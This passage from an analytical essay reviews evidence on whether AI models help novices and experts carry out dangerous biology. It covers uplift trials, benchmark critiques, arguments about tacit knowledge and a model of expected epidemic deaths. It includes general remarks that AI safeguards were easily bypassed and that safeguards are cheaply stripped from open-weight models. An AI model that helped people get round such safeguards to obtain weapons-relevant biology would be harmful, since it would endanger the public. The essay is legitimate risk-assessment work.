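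These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget ordinary harms. But a survey participant can worry about everything at once, while a company with 20 safety testers has to take testers off one subject to put them on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

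### What death counts leave out

Slovic thought the public had a broader idea of risk than experts did, not simply a mistaken one. It included whether victims had consented, whether the danger fell on people who gained nothing from it, and whether it threatened future generations. He also argued that a small accident in a new technology can reasonably cause more alarm than a deadlier accident of a familiar kind, because it may be a signal that nobody understands the technology well.

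Not all of these features justify giving biological weapons higher priority. Fraud victims don't consent either, nor do the women whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes, so a developer that cited consent or fairness to put epidemics on its list would have to consider those harms by the same standard. Scale is the stronger argument. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that wanted less talk of an AI "doomsday", defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That principle is consistent with expected harm and doesn't excuse probability neglect.

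Kasperson and colleagues go further and reject the distinction between "true" and "distorted" risk. They argue that public reaction helps determine how large a risk is. Counting only deaths would miss nearly all the consequences of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They expected the radiation would probably kill no one, but the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide.

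Bioterrorism has caused few deaths, but the 2001 anthrax letters had a similar effect. The five deaths they caused amount to $50 million at the $10 million per life used in the first section. Schmitt and Zacchia estimated in 2012 that decontaminating the affected buildings had cost about $320 million. That sum leaves out lost work and the antibiotics that thousands of people took as a precaution.

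In the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear led many Americans to drive instead of fly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year, roughly six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway.

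Kasperson and colleagues argue that public reaction is part of the damage. Including it raises the harm per success in the formula for expected harm, which strengthens the case for preventing attacks that people dread. But this doesn't justify giving a dreaded harm unlimited extra weight, because analysts can estimate the effects of public reaction, as they can deaths or damaged buildings. Some of the harm is also avoidable, since better information about the dangers of driving might have saved lives in 2001. Perceptions of risk can also be wrong, and if people drove because they overestimated the danger of flying, the extra deaths are as much a reason not to follow dread as a reason to prevent attacks.

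### What would show that dread shaped the lists

None of this research shows that dread or salience influenced the lists that developers and governments wrote. The psychologists studied members of the public and a small group of experts, and the AI surveys recorded what people believed or worried about. The researchers did not observe a company deciding what to track. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, which are among the most dreaded hazards, to its research categories, and this counts against the simplest version of the claim.

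The most direct evidence of distortion would be internal records, if a developer disclosed which capabilities it considered, how much harm it expected from each, and why it chose some over others. The case for distortion would be strong if the developer had expected more harm from fraud than from a capability on its list, and none of its stated criteria explained why it left fraud out. The developer would then resemble the US agency that knew about leaded petrol but concentrated on food and water. If the criteria did explain the omission, the developer might still have chosen them with a vivid catastrophe in mind, and earlier drafts of the criteria might show whether it had.

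Researchers could also look at when companies change their lists. If a company added a capability soon after heavy news coverage, without new test results or legal duties, salience would be a likely cause. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face breach doesn't meet these conditions, because the breach was frightening but also revealed what the model could do.

An experiment could separate the two influences more cleanly. Researchers could give people who write safety frameworks a description of an imaginary AI capability, with figures for the number of attempts, the chance of success, the deaths per success, the recovery time and the harm from public reaction. Everyone would see the same figures, but half would read that the deaths came from an engineered pathogen, and half that they came from something less dreaded, such as contaminated medicines. If the pathogen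 group consistently demanded stricter safeguards, dread would be a likely reason. The participants would have to be people who actually make these decisions, and there may be only a few dozen of them at the largest companies, so the experiment could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

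## Whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Most published uplift studies are about biological weapons. Volunteers in these studies do safe parts of the work: writing plans, answering questions about failed experiments, or handling harmless organisms in a laboratory. AI has helped people a great deal on the written tasks. In the only large laboratory trial, it helped a little or not at all, but that trial used models from mid-2025.

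### Plans and protocols

Two of the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed in 2024 compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at RAND, asked small teams to play terrorists and plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the teams with a language model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

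Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, which contributed to its decision to activate the ASL-3 protections, produced a much larger ratio, 2.53. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. An outside grader is less likely to mark leniently, but can judge only the written plan, and some mistakes show up only in the laboratory. Better models probably explain part of the jump from no significant gain to 2.53, but the jump doesn't measure their progress, because the tasks, the participants and the scoring also changed.

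The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, comes closer to laboratory work. The institute asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute had also carried out some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring was accurate.

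The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not the ratio of chances defined in the first section. If 10% of people succeeded without AI, it would mean that 34% succeeded with it, a ratio of chances of 3.4. If 50% succeeded without AI, 82% would succeed with it, a ratio of only 1.6. Either way the gain is large, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

### Exams for virologists

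The claim that AI surpasses virologists in knowledge of virology comes mainly from one exam, the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with academic partners to write its 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. They looked for problems whose answers people can't easily find with a search engine. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in 2025 that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, notes that o3 beat 94% of the experts. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

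The test's strict format helps explain why experts scored only 22%. Each question lists several statements, and the answer counts only if the test-taker marks every one correctly. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike virologists at work, could not consult colleagues or repeat an experiment.

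A more serious problem for anyone worried about novices is that an expert wrote each question, so it already describes precisely, in the right vocabulary, what went wrong. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and put them into words before a model can help.

The exams are also wearing out. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed test results with item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. In a common form, it models each question like this:

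chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once θ is far above b for every new model, they all answer correctly and the question no longer distinguishes between them. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology questions have reached that point. Recent gains are mostly on hard questions, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks. An average over a whole exam can therefore hide progress on the hard questions.

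### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can use this knowledge. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices who could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat human experts without AI on three of the four test sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

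A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, or a ratio of 3.4. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 3.9, which is nearer to the published figure of 4.16, so that figure may be closer to a ratio of odds than a ratio of scores.

Six of the eight test sets relied on just ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, who worked through many questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. This design cancels out differences in ability between people, but ten is a small sample. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and mostly did one long task each. Some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models. Zhang and colleagues probably made the measured uplift smaller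 by giving everyone the key scientific paper for the longest virology problem, so people without AI didn't have to find it.

AI on its own often did better than novices using it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, well below what o3 had scored alone. They would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers, but they couldn't tell which answers those were. Novices' failure to use much of what a model offers reduces the danger, but a little practice might be enough to correct it.

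Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview, the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found it cheap and almost trivial to strip the safeguards from capable open-weight models. Trials that switch off a model's safeguards are therefore not unrealistic.

### Novices at the bench

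Very few researchers have put novices in a laboratory to test this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done such work. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

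The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could talk and look at images, repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model avoided this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups with and without AI. The researchers count four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but their description of the attempts includes only two successes without AI.

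*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial fifteen times as large, with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols or biology teaching. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked.

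The tasks used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues registered that measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each came from. Those precautions are reassuring given that one of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

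| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. For the core tasks it was 76%, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped people finish them. But people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier.

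The significant result for growing cells deserves some caution because it comes from one of several tests, any of which could have given a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The analysis also left out people who missed too many sessions, but these exclusions probably didn't create the difference, since they removed 13 people with AI and 12 without.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Outside experts and forecasters expected lower success rates in both groups, 12% and 27%. A trial of about 150 people would probably have detected gaps of that size.

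Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect. Suppose AI doubled the odds of success. At the internet group's rate, researchers would expect about five completions without AI and nine or ten with it. But luck typically moves each of those counts by two or three, so the trial could easily miss a real doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

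In Hong and colleagues' trial, five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. That is a ratio of roughly 2.6, and the trial would have reported "no significant difference" for nearly any smaller gain. The Los Alamos researchers had recommended tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because an easy task hides uplift. The trial shows that a task also hides uplift when it is so hard that almost nobody can finish it even with AI.

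Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 86% probability that it helps at all. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success and also with AI more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

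The estimate of 1.42 cannot be multiplied across successive tasks, because Hong and colleagues counted success at each task among everyone in the group, including people who never got far enough to try it. Multiplying it across three tasks would give a factor of 2.9, but their model's direct estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a factor of three or more. The result would not meet the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for claiming safety, because the data don't rule out a ratio above 1.5. The trial is still evidence against the idea that exam scores translate directly into laboratory skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters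 and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial makes it very unlikely that the models of that time gave a fivefold uplift.

It is uncertain whether such a trial exaggerates or understates how much AI would help outside the laboratory. The participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no need for secrecy, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A real attacker would lack those advantages. But an attacker could spend longer than 156 hours, study at home and practise getting better answers, all of which the trial prevented or limited. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model.

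### Whether the models or the hands failed

Some people concluded from the trial that chatbots can't teach tacit knowledge, while others thought the 2025 models had just given bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They focused on the DNA task because its first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method of joining them, needs no manual skill. A model with enough information should be able to advise on that choice.

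Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 77 people with AI requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people had the wrong combination, four more had the wrong method, and another 17 never requested any materials. That left 29 people who reached the hands-on step with a choice that could work, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. This is almost twice the 21% implied by the earlier count (12 of 56), which had made poor lab technique look like the main problem.

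If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because people who choose carefully probably also work carefully, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the maximum. These figures also cover only the people who had AI. Measuring how much bad advice reduced uplift would require knowing how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes. In the original trial, people with AI fell behind only at finishing the DNA task, which does fit the explanation Rodriguez and colleagues give.

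Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but they knew which mistakes had mattered before they looked at the newer models, and checking for errors that older models made will tend to make any newer model look better. Correct advice would also not have been enough for everyone, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice still failed.

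A new trial would settle more than further study of the old transcripts. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence covers models that few people would now choose to use. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the 2025 trial, recommends running a trial about every six months and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to organise them, not of money.

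### How strong a barrier tacit knowledge is

People who doubt that AI can turn a novice into an attacker usually point to tacit knowledge. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in the same Hindustan Times article that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Someone has to understand why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time, which a textbook alone can't teach.

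Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply with colleagues at SecureBio that the phrase lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
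| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic ones, so a novice might become dangerous without ever being able to become a good virologist. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic-engineering competition each year.

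These numbers don't quite support the claim. They show that many people have laboratory skills, which matters for the question of trained attackers, but not that people acquire those skills alone. Most of those students had teachers, working equipment and somebody to ask, all of which a lone attacker would lack.

The Boston trial is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded within eight weeks. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource, including any single AI model, so people can apparently learn some supposedly tacit skills from video. But only one novice in 15 from the internet group completed the whole sequence of three core tasks.

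History also suggests that laboratory skill is only part of what a biological attack requires. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, partly because it used a strain meant for vaccines. RAND's Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path, with technical, practical and motivational obstacles throughout.

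The disagreement therefore depends on how much expert judgement the easiest harmful route requires. Jia and colleagues think it requires very little. Readers have to take much of that premise on trust, because a public article can't describe such a route in enough detail for outsiders to check.

AI could weaken the barrier even if the sceptics are right about the need for judgement, because models do best on the kind of troubleshooting that takes people years to learn. UK AISI reports that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on its troubleshooting questions. The experts averaged about 44%. It also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more succeeded more often. But it published no success rates, and the heavier users may have succeeded because they were more persistent. Hong and colleagues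 found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

### Novices or trained people

Company thresholds and most trials focus on novices because there are so many of them. If AI could give any angry person a virologist's skills, there would be far more possible attackers. But trained people start closer to success, and they can tell when a model is wrong. The ability to spot errors could be decisive, given how often bad advice defeated the Boston novices.

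The risk AI adds depends on how likely people are to succeed without it and how many of them try, as well as on how much it improves their chances. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a novice has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding and AI makes success five times as likely. Suppose a trained biologist has one chance in 100 and AI raises that chance by a fifth. AI then adds four chances in 100,000 for the novice and 200 in 100,000 for the biologist. Novices attempting an attack would have to outnumber trained biologists attempting one by 50 to one for AI to add as much risk through the novices.

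Untrained people outnumber trained ones by far more than that, but the risk depends on how many in each group would try, and nobody has good figures for this. The novice's baseline chance of success matters just as much. If it were one in 100 million instead of one in 100,000, a fivefold uplift would hardly matter however many novices there were.

The evidence on trained people is thin but points towards uplift. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, although both gains could have been due to chance. The biosecurity experts who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 also thought it would help people with laboratory experience more than beginners. Experts may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and notice incomplete answers. Hong and colleagues mention this advantage in discussing why the novices in their trial gained less than exam scores had suggested. In that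 trial, people with more biology experience did not clearly benefit more from AI, but all the participants were close to being novices.

Newer company tests more closely resemble the work of trained virologists. In 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or safety document, with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The card describes a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol and graders counted critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the protocol fail. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for people using Mythos Preview, 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported 11.6 for people with only the internet.

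The help was substantial, but nobody produced a complete protocol. One critical failure can be enough to stop an experiment, so cutting the average number of critical failures from 11.6 to 4.3 might leave the chance of success close to zero, but it would also leave much less for a skilled colleague to correct. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, though that may reflect differences between the groups of participants as much as between the models.

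In Anthropic's second trial on plans for a biological catastrophe, the graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. On a different task, predicting how a genetic sequence will behave, Mythos Preview on average outperformed three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists. A model can evidently match experts at some computer-based parts of biology and still be unreliable for a whole project.

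Anthropic treats the question about novices as settled in practice, and already treats several models as able to give significant help to people with basic training who want to make known weapons. This is a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and laboratory evidence of significant help is still missing. MCNAIR's outside review of Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that the company now concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up considerably. The reviewers, who know of no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026, want larger trials with human participants and new tests designed with outsiders.

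A laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run than the one in Boston. Trained biologists differ widely in what they already know, so a fair comparison needs many of them, and they are expensive and busy. They might finish a safe task without help, and a task hard enough to show whether AI helps could teach them something dangerous. GovAI recommends piloting designs for such trials now. AI may help trained people mostly by saving time on work they could eventually have done alone, so researchers could give experts a harmless but unfamiliar project and record how long they take and how many attempts fail.

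## From biological uplift to expected deaths, with and without countermeasures

A laboratory trial measures how often people succeed with and without AI. It can't measure how many people would try to start an epidemic, whether they would evade the authorities, or how many people would die. To turn a trial result into an expected death toll, an analyst has to estimate these quantities and multiply them. Murray and colleagues think no formula can calculate the risk directly from a model's abilities, because the links between them are too complex. Instead, they have experts practise on simple forecasting exercises and then estimate each quantity.

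### A model with six inputs

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that one person or a group of up to five engineers a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so the total biological risk would be higher. He chose contagious viruses because they can kill many more people. Other agents would cause 1,000 deaths a year only if more than ten attacks a year each killed over 100 people.

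The model multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths a year = people with the education and money × share able to make the virus × share able to overcome practical obstacles × share who would try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The practical obstacles include DNA screening and the police. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for three groups of people:

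| Righetti's central estimates | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money, worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Able to overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
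| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti's tables label the row on obstacles as the share of people who are caught or stopped, but he uses it as the share who succeed. For all three groups, he assumes that a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.

Without AI, the expected number of attacks by the biologists is 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or 0.006 a year. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.008 a year, or about one attack every 120 years. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. Righetti reports 0.15% because he repeated the calculation 100,000 times with inputs drawn at random from a range and took the middle result.

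With AI, his estimate rises to 1.05% a year. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (90% range 146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). At $8.75 million a life, the 12,000 added deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year.

The inputs vary widely in quality. The estimate of the number of people is based on statistics on degrees and wealth, and the estimate of deaths is based on records of natural epidemics. The evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. Some experts told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources. He found willingness to attack the hardest input to estimate.

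### How much of the increase comes from the trial

The figures with AI are for a future system, which Righetti defines by two test results. In the first, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of graduates in a trial who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, security experts rate attack plans written with AI as satisfactory.

The Boston trial in the previous section, which used a harmless virus, didn't come close to the first result. It was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. But the 95% interval for the difference between the groups extends only to about seven percentage points in AI's favour, so the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a ten-point gain.

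Even if a future trial did find a ten-point gain, that result would account for only part of Righetti's increase. Multiplying his central estimates and introducing his changes one at a time gives:

| Changes, each added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises among biologists and other people | 0.69% |
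| Willingness to try doubles among graduates and other people | 1.14% |

An elevenfold rise in graduates' laboratory success only roughly triples the total risk, because biologists with doctorates account for most of the risk without AI. A trial of graduates would measure only this rise in success, which accounts for about a third of the increase in risk. Nearly half of the increase in risk comes from Righetti's assumption that more people would try once they heard AI could help them.

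AI's help with planning does not change any figure in the table. Righetti assumes that this help makes the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but that the people AI newly enables to make a virus are less capable than the few who could already make one. He treats these two effects as cancelling out. If AI doubled the share of graduates and other people who overcame the obstacles, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 2% rather than 1.1%.

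### The inputs that matter most

Because the estimate multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them for everyone doubles the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore those that are least certain or that AI could change most. Righetti's 90% ranges span a factor of 100 for biologists' willingness to try, graduates' willingness to try, and deaths per epidemic, but a factor of four for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

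He also changed the inputs for graduates alone. When he raised their laboratory success to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he instead raised their willingness to one person per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both pushed them above 100,000. Willingness looks more important here partly because he raised it about 33-fold and laboratory success only tenfold. Most of the danger comes from the combination, and willingness probably depends on the chance of success. Someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months for a 20% chance.

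AI could also make epidemics deadlier. Righetti considers a scenario in which it helps people identify a more dangerous virus as well as make one. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because he assumes an epidemic of such a virus would kill ten million people.

These totals may be too low for a calculation of expected harm. Righetti calls them expected deaths, but they are medians, and a few very deadly outcomes raise the average well above the median. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for products of uncertain numbers, then:

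average = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(top of the 90% range ÷ bottom) ÷ 3.29

Both of his ranges give a σ of about 1.7, so the averages are about four times the medians. Expected deaths would then be about 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it, and AI would add 50,000 deaths instead of 12,000.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model. The experts' median estimate was 5,000 deaths a year without AI and 7,000 with it, a much smaller increase than Righetti estimated. The reviewers had read his reasoning first, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

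Righetti correctly concludes that an AI system with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the definition is based on the size of a plausible disaster, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet it at almost any probability. His estimate is more useful for deciding how much to spend on safeguards. He recommends targeted safeguards, because tens of thousands of expected deaths a year are grave but comparable to other public health problems.

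### Weak attackers and powerful ones

Five years earlier, Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many people with few resources are more dangerous than the few with a great deal. They modelled an attack as a chain of N steps, all of which must succeed. An attacker's chance at each step rises with the attacker's power, and power follows a power law, so weak attackers greatly outnumber strong ones. If the steps are independent and equally hard:

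expected successes from a group = people in the group × (chance of success at each step)^N

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes six steps, and that a million weak attackers each have a 10% chance of completing each step while ten powerful ones have a 90% chance. The weak group produces one successful attack and the powerful group about five. If AI makes two of the steps trivial, the weak group produces 100 and the powerful group about seven. *Who Should We Fear More* likewise concludes that a successful attack is more likely to come from a powerful attacker when the chain of steps is long, but that this quickly reverses as the chain gets shorter.

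Righetti's figures show the same change. Without AI, he expects biologists with doctorates to account for about three-quarters of attacks. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and graduates account for 60%. Most current risk therefore comes from trained people, whom the laboratory trials have hardly studied, while most of the risk added by a very capable AI system would come from people with less training.

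Both models multiply the chances of success at each step, which underestimates the overall chance if the same people tend to do well at every step. Someone able and patient enough to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding the police. Righetti allows for this by raising graduates' chance of overcoming practical obstacles, but this adjustment is based on his judgement.

### Why biological attacks have been rare

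Righetti cites a count in which biological terrorism killed nine people from 1970 to 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) describes a project with scientists from more than 30 Swiss academic institutes, most of whom considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that many of the necessary tools had existed for years, yet the anthrax letters were the only large misuse of research.

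This record rules out only yearly risks above about 6%. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in 50 years, and if it were 1%, there would still be a 61% chance. The techniques for building viruses have also improved a great deal since 1970.

The effect of AI depends on why attacks have been rare. Either many people would like to start an epidemic but lack the ability, or almost nobody wants to. Both explanations can fit the same history, as these invented figures show:

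| All figures invented | Little ability | Little intent |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 100 | 0.02 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 0.01% | 50% |
| Attacks a year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Attacks a year if AI makes success ten times as likely, up to 100% | 0.1 | 0.02 |

AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by ten if lack of ability is the barrier, but can at most double it if lack of intent is the barrier, because the few people who try already succeed half the time.

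There is some evidence for each explanation. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. However, no terrorist has successfully used a contagious pathogen, and the most common explanation is that doing so is technically difficult. Righetti's interviewees also named Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose anthrax attack in Tokyo failed, and Ted Kaczynski, the American letter bomber, as attackers who might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible.

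In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview published by the Combating Terrorism Center, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy gives both kinds of reason: an inherited cultural taboo and the difficulty of laboratory work for beginners. The difficulty may also discourage people from forming the intention at all. If so, AI that made the work easier could increase both ability and intent, the combination that raised Righetti's estimate most.

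His inputs favor the explanation that people are held back by a lack of ability. He concluded from past cases that about two science graduates in 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have. But he set willingness at a level that implies about 18, because he believes public records miss many attempts. One reason is that American law enforcement agencies don't have to report plots they stop. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year in the United States try to make or use the poison ricin, about thirty times the public count. Intelligence agencies may know whether such estimates are right, but outside analysts can't check them.

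### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate directly how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They also asked how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that likelihood.

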